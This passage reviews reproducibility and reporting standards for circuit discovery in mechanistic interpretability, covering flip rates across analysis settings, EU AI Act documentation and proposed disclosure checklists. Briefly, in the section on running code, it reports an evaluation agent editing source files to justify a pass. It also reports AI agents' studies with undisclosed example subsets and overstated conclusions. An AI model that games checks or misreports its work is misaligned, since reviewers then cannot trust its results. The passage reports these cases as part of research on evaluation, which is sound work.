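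| Search settings and ablation | The prompts and the model | How much the result depends on the researchers' choices |
| Training runs | The task and the method | Whether the result holds for other models trained the same way |

Thirty runs of an algorithm give 435 pairs of circuits, but the pairs are not independent, because each circuit appears in 29 of them. An interval that treated them as independent would be far too narrow. Geng and colleagues present their pooled counts only as descriptions of the circuits they tested.

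Variation between training runs is often impossible to measure. Kousar and Zia used 50,000 images and ten shuffles per block, but MambaVision's developers have released only one trained model of each size. Kousar and Zia's narrow intervals therefore apply only to those networks.

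## How far conclusions move across 15,840 analysis settings

Different searches can return different circuits, but readers often care more about the conclusion drawn from a circuit than about its individual edges. To check whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion, Mahale (August 2026) varied seven analysis choices at once and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might include in its EU AI Act documentation. Most pairs of settings produced different statements, although much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes.

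### What the AI Act asks for

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some biometric systems, to draw up technical documentation so that authorities can check whether the systems comply. Mahale relies on three provisions and quotes them accurately, but their full wording is less demanding than the quoted parts suggest.

The closest fit is point 2(b) of the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" among the design specifications. Point 2(e), which is mainly about human oversight, calls for providers to assess the measures that help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its outputs. This is different from explaining how the model produces them. The remaining provision, the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's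 role in certain decisions about them. Deployers, not providers, owe this explanation, so it isn't part of the technical documentation.

None of these provisions mentions circuits, and a provider could probably describe a system's general logic without one. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the documentation duty doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Still, some companies may use circuits in this documentation. Glassbox, a toolkit that Mahale also wrote, drafts Annex IV documentation and includes circuit discovery.

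### From 1,320 searches to nine statements

The study runs GPT-2 small on the name-completion task IOI, using Miller and colleagues' software. Mahale took every option from a published implementation, fixed the plan before the main experiment, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes.

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Search objective | 7, of which 6 ran |
| Ablation type | 7 |
| Source of the altered prompts | 4, used by 5 of the ablation types |
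| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |
| Metric | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |

Two of the ablation types don't use altered prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation type and prompt source. With six objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, this makes 1,320 searches. After each search, the metric and threshold determine how many edges the circuit keeps. Their 12 combinations bring the total to 15,840 specifications, or complete sets of analysis choices. The plan had 18,480, but every search with one further objective crashed. In 8,279 of the 15,840 specifications, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 circuits.

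Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement. The main version has nine possible statements, which combine where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) with its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale used code rather than a language model so that the same circuit would always produce the same statement.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications whose statements differ:

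flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of specifications that give a particular statement, *N* is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over all statements. If three analysts out of five write "early layers" and two write "late layers", 4 of the 10 pairs of analysts agree, so the flip rate is 60%. With nine equally common statements, the flip rate would be about 89%, the highest value possible in a large grid.

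### Most pairs disagree

The flip rate was 73.2%, above the 20% cut-off for instability that Mahale had set in advance. The most common statement had a share of 41.1%. Mahale proposes treating a statement as fit to file only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% would require shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%.

Simpler statements also failed. The simplest, written for people affected by a decision, says only which part of the prompt mattered most and has two possible values. The more common value appeared in 72.9% of settings, and 39.5% of pairs of settings disagreed, where the maximum for two values is about 50%.

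The two most common statements in the main version, "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), mostly describe circuits of very different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The counts imply that all 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the "early" statement, while about two thirds of the 2,492 circuits with 10 edges led to the "late" one. These two sizes make up 60% of all circuits.

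Size also affects how much the circuits overlap. The median pair shares only 4% of its edges, as measured by the Jaccard index, which can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger one's. For example, a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an index of 0.001. In 47% of pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their index could not have been above 0.04 whatever edges they contained. Among the other pairs, nearly half have an index above 0.21. The circuits still differ a lot, but the 4% figure makes them look less related than they are.

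### Comparing circuits of the same size

Removing size from the statement, leaving only the layers, lowers the flip rate to 57.3%. Keeping the full statement but comparing only circuits of the same size lowers it to 27.5%, and doing both lowers it to 27.1%. The 27.1% rate is the best evidence that the disagreement is about more than size, and its 95% interval (25.5% to 28.6%) is entirely above the 20% cut-off.

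The average of 27.5% hides large differences between sizes. For comparison, Mahale also applied the code to random sets of edges.

| Edges in circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
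| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The average flip rate of 27% includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which always led to the same statement. For circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate between circuits of the same size is 45%, so someone who wants a small, readable circuit faces more disagreement than the average.

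The comparison with random edges reverses in the same way. Between circuits of the same size, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate (27.5%) than random edges (42.3%). Across all sizes, discovered circuits had a higher flip rate (73.2%, compared with 67.7%), which makes the searches look worse than random edges. The reversal happens because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it always produces the same statement. Mahale reports both comparisons and warns against drawing a conclusion from the one across all sizes.

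The filing criterion detects unstable statements, but detecting uninformative ones also requires a control, such as random edge sets. Random sets of 1,000 edges agree 100% of the time, so a statement based on them would pass at any tolerance. A vague statement such as "the model uses attention heads" would also pass.

### Which choice matters most

Mahale also measured the flip rate among specifications that have one choice in common.

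| Choice in common | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Source of the altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation type | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

On this measure the metric matters most, and standardising the ablation type hardly reduces the disagreement. A separate analysis of circuit size gave nearly the opposite result. The metric accounted for 0.7% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the interaction between ablation type and altered prompts accounted for 78.8%. Mahale concludes that a standards body that looked only at circuit structure would standardise the ablation type and leave almost all of the disagreement in place.

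One reason for the mismatch is that size and statement are different outcomes. Doubling a circuit from 5,000 to 10,000 edges doesn't change the statement, while two circuits with 1,000 edges each lead to different statements about half of the time.

The other reason is that an interaction depends on two choices, so fixing only the ablation type or only the source of the prompts leaves the other free to vary. Mahale does not report the flip rate with both fixed. Together they determine most of the variation in size, and size accounts for most of the disagreement, so fixing both would probably lower the flip rate by much more than the 3 percentage points from fixing ablation type alone.

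The metric's lead is also less certain than it looks, because far more specifications were discarded for some metrics than for others. Comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, lost only 13 of its 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, lost 3,083 of 3,960. As a result, 77% of the pairs that share a metric use comprehensiveness. The 59.4% therefore mostly describes what would happen if everyone used comprehensiveness, and a standard based on another metric could do better or worse.

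These results suggest that the first reporting requirement should be the circuit's size, with the metric and threshold that determined it. Size takes no extra work to report, and matching it reduces disagreement more than matching any of the seven choices. The second requirement should be the ablation type and the source of its replacement activations, reported together because neither is informative without the other.

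### How far the result generalises

The 73.2% figure weights every combination in the grid equally, whereas analysts tend to use their software's defaults or copy settings from earlier papers, so it is not the probability that two real analysts would disagree. The narrow interval around it (72.5% to 73.8%) describes only this grid. Mahale calls the result a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. But adding an option could also lower the flip rate, if its circuits mostly led to the most common statement.

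One author designed the code that writes the statements. Mahale tried ten alternatives that changed the size boundaries or dropped size from the statements. Those that kept size gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the exact boundaries have little effect on the rate. There is no such test for the boundaries between early, middle and late layers. More importantly, the statements don't include what the circuit does. An analyst might instead write that the model detects the repeated name and copies the other one, and two circuits in different layers could both support that. It is unknown how often such statements would change.

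The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m with 924 searches but had not run it when the paper came out. Larger models have more layers and components, which could raise or lower the flip rate.

### Different circuits, same computation

Another objection is that the searches may be finding different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this for a copying task. When the researchers repeated a search in Pythia-1.4b on new word sequences of similar frequency, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy when tested on another run's sequences.

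Edges that appeared only in circuits for one frequency range were nearly as useful on the other ranges. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them to a core shared by all the circuits raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own range and 73 points on the others.

Mahale's answer is that the circuits in the grid don't behave alike. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

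κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so an observed agreement of 58% gives a kappa of 0. In Mahale's study kappa was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit fails on barely helps predict which ones another fails on.

That is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports a kappa near zero between circuits from the same frequency range, which it treats as interchangeable. Those circuits make few errors, and the errors vary from run to run. Mahale's 10-edge circuits, a third of the total, are right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Two circuits that can't do the task will fail on different prompts whether or not they come from the same mechanism.

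The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the ablation, metric and threshold fixed for each model during its main searches, and in the four larger models each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied all of these settings and kept many circuits that perform much worse. The missing experiment would take only the circuits in Mahale's grid that do the task well and test whether the edges specific to one setting also help under the others.

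*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also identifies a choice that Mahale's grid leaves out. The paper's main tests keep only the edges that the search selected. When the researchers kept every outgoing edge of each selected component, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. Two analysts with the same list of edges could therefore reach different conclusions about whether it explains the behaviour.

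Even if all the circuits came from one mechanism, an authority that received one report about early layers and another about late layers couldn't tell that both described parts of the same mechanism. A practical response is to repeat the search and base the statement on edges that appear in most runs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends.

### Disclosure or standardisation

Disclosing analysis settings lets readers see why two statements might differ and compare only results with matching settings, but the statements still disagree. A standard that fixes the settings makes statements agree more often, but readers no longer see how much the statements depend on those settings, and every provider could file the same wrong one. Mahale's results also show that standardising one choice is not enough, since most pairs still disagree even when the metric is fixed.

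The AI Act allows both approaches. Under point 7 of Annex IV, providers list the harmonised standards they applied or, where they applied none, describe in detail the solutions they used instead. The European Union acknowledges in its 2026 amendment that standards for high-risk systems are late. Until a standard covers circuit analysis, disclosure is the more realistic option.

Mahale's filing criterion is a third approach. Providers would declare a range of defensible settings, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report how many settings lead to the same statement and how many produce no circuit. The advantage is that no authority has to decide which setting is correct. However, a provider could raise the share of agreement by leaving out settings that lead to a different statement, and requiring a cited source for each option only partly prevents this. An authority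 would probably have to set the range itself, which is also a form of standardisation, but readers could still see how much the statement depends on the settings.

The amount of computation could be a larger obstacle. Mahale needed 1,320 searches for one behaviour in GPT-2 small, using fast gradient-based methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used the slower ACDC method and needed about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. For a much larger model, a provider might be able to run only a few well-chosen variations, such as two ablation types with two sources of replacement prompts each, at one fixed circuit size.

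## Proposed disclosure lists and a worked example

Mahale designed the filing criterion for companies that answer to an authority. In 2026, several groups proposed disclosure lists for research papers. These lists overlap less than one might expect because each group was worried about a different failure.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, are concerned with papers that say a circuit causes a behaviour. Economists who make causal claims state the conditions under which their data would support the claim, which they call identification assumptions. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. A faithfulness score measures what happened when researchers intervened on a model. Concluding that the circuit produces the behaviour in the untouched model takes further assumptions, and for activation patching Lin and Liu list three:

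- The circuit contains every path that produces the behaviour.
- The intervention does not switch on a parallel path that is normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

The name-completion circuit found by Wang and colleagues violates the second assumption, since its Backup Name Mover Heads take over when other heads stop working. Wang and colleagues discovered these backup heads and included them in the circuit, so Lin and Liu's claim that they never engaged with this concern is unfair. But a numbered list of assumptions would have made readers ask how the backup heads affect the 87% figure.

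Researchers can test some of these assumptions. One assumption about SAEs is that their features are the model's own units, rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. This evidence against the assumption appeared only after other papers had relied on it.

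The resulting protocol requires authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it. They must list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, they must provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. They must also discuss how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

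Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that current ones fall short. They chose the papers by hand, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats. The two papers that made the distinction were both critiques of existing methods.

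A second audit covered 30 papers and also found no dedicated section, but this adds almost nothing because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions for only 57% of papers (Cohen's kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to code, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

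The ten-paper audit is enough to show that the practice is rare in prominent work. However, the protocol would not make percentages comparable, because a paper could meet all five requirements without saying whether it used zero or mean ablation.

### Settings that someone else can rerun

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering the settings behind a percentage. It opens with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

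In a paper at ACL, a major conference on language processing, Lan and colleagues mainly propose an online platform on which researchers would debate and revise reporting guidelines for interpretability. As an example of such guidelines, they suggest reporting the interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so that an auditor can recompute the same statistics. Their precedent is MIAME ("minimum information about a microarray experiment"), a biology standard from 2001. It lists the minimum that biologists must report for others to interpret, reproduce and compare microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

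In their invented example, a hospital wants to use a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks, and a study claims to have found the components responsible. Auditors confirm that the altered prompts are realistic and that the results reproduce, but find that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recompute the results with logit difference, several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, so they reject the study's central claim.

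The study in this story disclosed its metric, so the auditors knew where to look, but they needed the code and prompts to find the problem. The disagreement between the two metrics doesn't establish which one is right, so rejecting the claim outright depends on the view that logit difference is the better measure.

Code matters for another reason, which is that it may not do what the paper describes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a study's text, runs its code and fills in a checklist. The checks cover four questions:

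- Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and do the key results come with error bars or tests?
- Does the code run, and does it compute what the text describes?
- Does an independent rerun reach the same results?
- Do the findings hold for another model or for new data?

In one case, an AI agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. The rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention, and the human judge had found nothing wrong. Another report said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for name completion, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference. In a third case, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

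Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 studies. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human judges found, plus 51 that they had missed. When the system could not run the code, its agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. This is good evidence that some undisclosed choices become visible only when someone runs the code, but weaker evidence about how common they are. Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, but AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. The human judges were three of the paper's own authors, with one judge per study.

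### Which circuit, and how the search broke ties

Some claims compare two circuits, for example the claim that two models solve a task in the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that such a claim can depend on a detail as small as a tie-breaking rule. They trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights set to zero, listed the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit, and compared the lists using the Jaccard index.

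| Order in which tied heads enter the list | Overlap, prompts both models solved | Overlap, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| By head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

An index of 0.666 means that the two lists share about eight of their ten heads. With random tie-breaking, they share only about half a head on average. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, so their numbering often determined which ones made the list, presumably favouring the same heads in both models. A different scoring method, which produced no ties at the cut-off, gave an overlap of 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance.

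Sheng and Fu's ranking of groups of models by circuit size was more robust. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. For one type of circuit, though, it changed when they raised the loss allowed for a pruned circuit from 0.04 to 0.08.

They therefore ask authors to state which circuit they are reporting, the extraction rule and pruning threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, and the random baseline. Authors should also say whether they count a head's query and key parts, which together determine where it attends, as one node or two, and whether they are comparing heads, groups of connections or something else. They should report any checks that limit the interpretation. The experiments cover only one synthetic task, but the point about ties applies to any top-ten list with equal scores at the cut-off.

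### Several tests instead of one score

Two other proposals ask for more measurements as well as more description. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built six tests into their software, CircuitKIT:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when the rest of the model gets activations from the altered prompt |
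| Ablation | Faithfulness when the rest of the model gets zeros or averages |
| Stability | Overlap and rank agreement between circuits found on different samples |
| Robustness | Change in the score when prompts are reworded, distracting text is added or names are swapped |
| Baseline comparison | Advantage over random circuits and over the components with the largest weights |
| Generalisation | Faithfulness on a related task, divided by faithfulness on the original one |

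An optional seventh test measures whether changes to the model based on the circuit have consistent effects when the search is repeated.

CircuitKIT marks a normalised score as invalid if its denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. This rule would have flagged the negative denominator in one of Wu and Barez's multiple-choice questions. The generalisation score is a ratio of faithfulness on two tasks, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 on both gets a perfect 1.0. Readers therefore need both faithfulness values as well as the ratio.

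The software also saves the task, model, search method and settings with the circuit, which makes disclosure nearly automatic. But users still have to know what the defaults do. When CircuitKIT builds a task from a user's own data, by default it drops any pair of prompts with different numbers of tokens, so a paper that named only the dataset would leave out this filter.

Barez and colleagues recommend that authors report all five dimensions of their framework, not only the favourable ones:

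- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the components account for.
- **Stability:** whether the findings survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people predict the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

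The last dimension is missing from the other lists, and it is the only one that tests whether anybody has understood anything.

A paper that followed this framework exactly would report percentages on two different scales. Sufficiency is the circuit's average score divided by the full model's average score, so 0% means a score of zero. Wang and colleagues' circuit has a sufficiency of 87% by this formula. Counterfactual recovery, which belongs to the first dimension, sets 0% at the model's score on a reference prompt, and averages the ratios instead of dividing the averages.

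Specificity has a similar problem:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects on the target and all control behaviours|

A circuit that affects every behaviour equally scores 50% with one control behaviour and 10% with nine. The score therefore means little unless authors state how many controls they used.

Sensitivity to settings is the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. If a circuit scores 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 under three settings, its sensitivity is 0.9 / 1.0, or 0.9. Trying more settings can widen the gap between highest and lowest but not narrow it, so a paper that tests many settings may look less reliable than one that tests few.

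### The lists item by item

The table also includes a shorter list from *Verdict Tier 2*, a page in an online guide to grading interpretability claims. The list covers what authors should report when they claim that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour.

| What authors would state or provide | Who includes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is causal, and on what assumptions | Lin and Liu |
| The exact circuit and its units | Lan and colleagues; Sheng and Fu; Seth and colleagues, in a saved file |
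| Search threshold | Lan and colleagues; Sheng and Fu, with the tie-breaking rule |
| Ablation type | Lan and colleagues; Seth and colleagues, who report several; *Verdict Tier 2* |
| Source of the replacement activations | Lan and colleagues, whose auditors inspect the altered prompts |
| Token positions | Nobody as a separate item |
| Metric | Lan and colleagues; Seth and colleagues |
| Order of averaging | Nobody as a separate item; the formulas of Barez and colleagues imply it |
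| 0% reference | Nobody as a separate item; the formulas of Seth and colleagues and Barez and colleagues imply it |
| Full model's raw score | *Verdict Tier 2*; Lan and colleagues, as a step in an audit |
| Test inputs | Lan and colleagues; Bai and colleagues; Barez and colleagues |
| Random control | Lan and colleagues; Sheng and Fu; Seth and colleagues; Barez and colleagues; *Verdict Tier 2* |
| Error bars or repeated runs | Lan and colleagues; Seth and colleagues; Bai and colleagues; Barez and colleagues; *Verdict Tier 2* |
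| Effects on other tasks | Seth and colleagues; Barez and colleagues; *Verdict Tier 2*, which accepts a statement that nobody tested this |
| Code and data | Lan and colleagues; Bai and colleagues |

Random controls and repeated runs are the most widely supported items. None of the lists separately includes token positions, the order of averaging or the 0% reference, although these are among the items with the largest known effects on a percentage. Readers could find all three from working code, but they would have to run it.

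### Objections to reporting standards

One objection is that the field is too young for standards, or changes too fast for them to last. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would at least show where researchers disagree, and that general methods such as activation patching have outlived many specific techniques. This reply is more convincing for disclosure than for required tests, because researchers can state which ablation type they used without knowing which is best. But disclosure lists also go out of date. A list from 2022 would probably have had no item for the token at which researchers ablate an SAE feature, which is one of the four items Noël now recommends. Lan and colleagues would keep the guidelines open to constant revision. Researchers who say they followed the guidelines would then need to give a date or version number for the claim to mean much.

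A second worry is that a completed checklist makes weak work look sound. Lin and Liu accept that authors could fill an assumptions section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty phrases. Lan and colleagues say passing an audit should be only one consideration among many, and their trial tool shows why. It uses a language model to check whether a written explanation provides evidence for each of ten items, and a toy account of the name-completion circuit passed eight. The tool assesses only the text, so it could not have detected an experiment's undisclosed use of the first 20 examples.

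Running the code is a better but incomplete safeguard. Bai and colleagues report that in early trials their evaluation agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. They mostly prevented this with stricter instructions and file restrictions. They also found yes-or-no items brittle when the evidence was mixed.

A sample disclosure can have every field filled in and still be wrong. One in *Verdict Tier 3*, another page of the online guide, describes the three Name Mover Heads as necessary and sufficient, with 87% recovery. In Wang and colleagues' paper, 87% is the score of all 26 heads, and removing those three lowers the logit difference by only 5%. The sample's numbers may be purely illustrative, but it looks authoritative.

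Fixing the criteria in advance offers some protection against choosing thresholds after seeing the results. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a checklist for interpretability papers that includes advance criteria. In its demonstration on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds the researchers had registered beforehand.

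Papers should report the settings behind a percentage even if, as some may argue, interpretability is engineering and an explanation is good enough if it helps people steer or repair a model. Lin and Liu exempt authors who avoid causal language from their protocol, which is reasonable for a list of causal assumptions but not for these settings. Lan and colleagues answer that "steers well" also needs a definition and a representative test. An engineer choosing between two circuits for pruning a model needs to know whether their scores came from the same ablation as much as a scientist does.

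The strongest objection concerns the time and resources required, and Barez and colleagues raise it against their own framework. They warn that evaluating all five dimensions may take prohibitive resources in large studies, and that experiments with human participants are slow and subjective. Checking other people's work is also slow. In Bai and colleagues' evaluation, human judges needed 2.2 hours per study on average, and often more than 3.35 hours when people had written the code. The AI system typically needed under 30 minutes for a study by an AI agent and about an hour for one by people.

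Most items in the table take almost no extra work to report, because authors had to choose an ablation type, a metric and a set of prompts before they could calculate any score. Only controls, repeated runs and tests on other tasks require new computation, and the amount varies widely. Scoring a hundred random circuits takes only ordinary runs of the model, while a hundred new searches may take more compute than authors have. A fair rule would require everyone to report the items that need no new computation and let authors mark those that need a lot as "not tested". The disclosures also need little space, since the details fit in an appendix or a data file and the essential ones fit in a paragraph.

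### "The circuit explains 87% of the behaviour", in full

The online guide already recommends something like that paragraph. In *Verdict Anatomy*, a claim has separate fields for the component, the behaviour, the model and task, and the strength of the evidence. An example in *How to Write a Verdict Statement* adds the number of test items and seeds, and ends with a line listing what remains untested.

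The table below applies the same idea to Wang and colleagues' percentage, using the fields that matter for an explained fraction. "Implied" means a reader can work out the entry from the paper's method or arithmetic. "Open" means the paper leaves the entry unstated or unclear.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Object and size | 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small; 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position | Stated |
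| Left running outside the circuit | Every MLP block | Stated |
| | All connections between the circuit's heads, including ones that are not part of the proposed circuit | Implied |
| Ablation type | Mean ablation of head outputs | Stated |
| Source of the replacement | Prompts with three unrelated names, averaged separately for each template and position | Stated |
| | Number of prompts in each average | Open; around seven per template, according to Miller and colleagues |
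| Token positions | Each head works only at its own positions; averages replace it elsewhere | Stated |
| Metric | Logit difference between the correct and the repeated name: 3.10 for the circuit, 3.56 for the model | Stated |
| Order of averaging | Average the logit differences, then divide | Stated |
| 0% reference | A logit difference of 0 | Implied |
| | Score of the model with every head ablated | Open |
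| Inputs | 15 templates in two name orders, filled from a list of 100 names | Stated |
| | Separate scores for the two name orders | Open |
| Filters | Whether the average includes the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, about 0.7% of the total | Open; it presumably does |
| Control | A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads: 97% | Stated |
| | Random circuits of the same size | Open |
| Spread | Variation across prompts, samples and searches | Open |

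Written out as a paragraph, the claim becomes:

> In GPT-2 small, 26 of 144 attention heads, each working only at specified token positions, produce an average logit difference of 3.10 between the correct and the repeated name, compared with 3.56 for the full model. This is 87%, counting a logit difference of 0 as 0% and averaging before dividing. We replaced all other head outputs with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template and position. All MLP blocks ran normally, and we did not cut connections between heads. The test prompts used 15 templates, two name orders and 100 names. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reached 97%. This disclosure leaves open how random circuits of the same size score, how many prompts we averaged over for the replacement values, whether we filtered the test prompts for correct answers, the scores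 by name order, and the spread across prompts, samples and searches. We did not test new templates, other tasks or other ablation types.

At about 140 words, this would fit in a figure caption. It also corrects the original sentence's impression that 26 heads alone account for most of the behaviour.

Among the open fields, the number of prompts in each average and the mix of the two name orders matter more than the filter, since both changed the score when Miller and colleagues varied them. The filter involves so few prompts that it could hardly change the result.

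The spread across searches can't be measured by rerunning the search with a new random seed, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit through a long manual investigation. The closest equivalent would be for a second team to analyse the same model without seeing the first team's results. For circuits found by hand, the accurate entry in this field will usually be "not tested".
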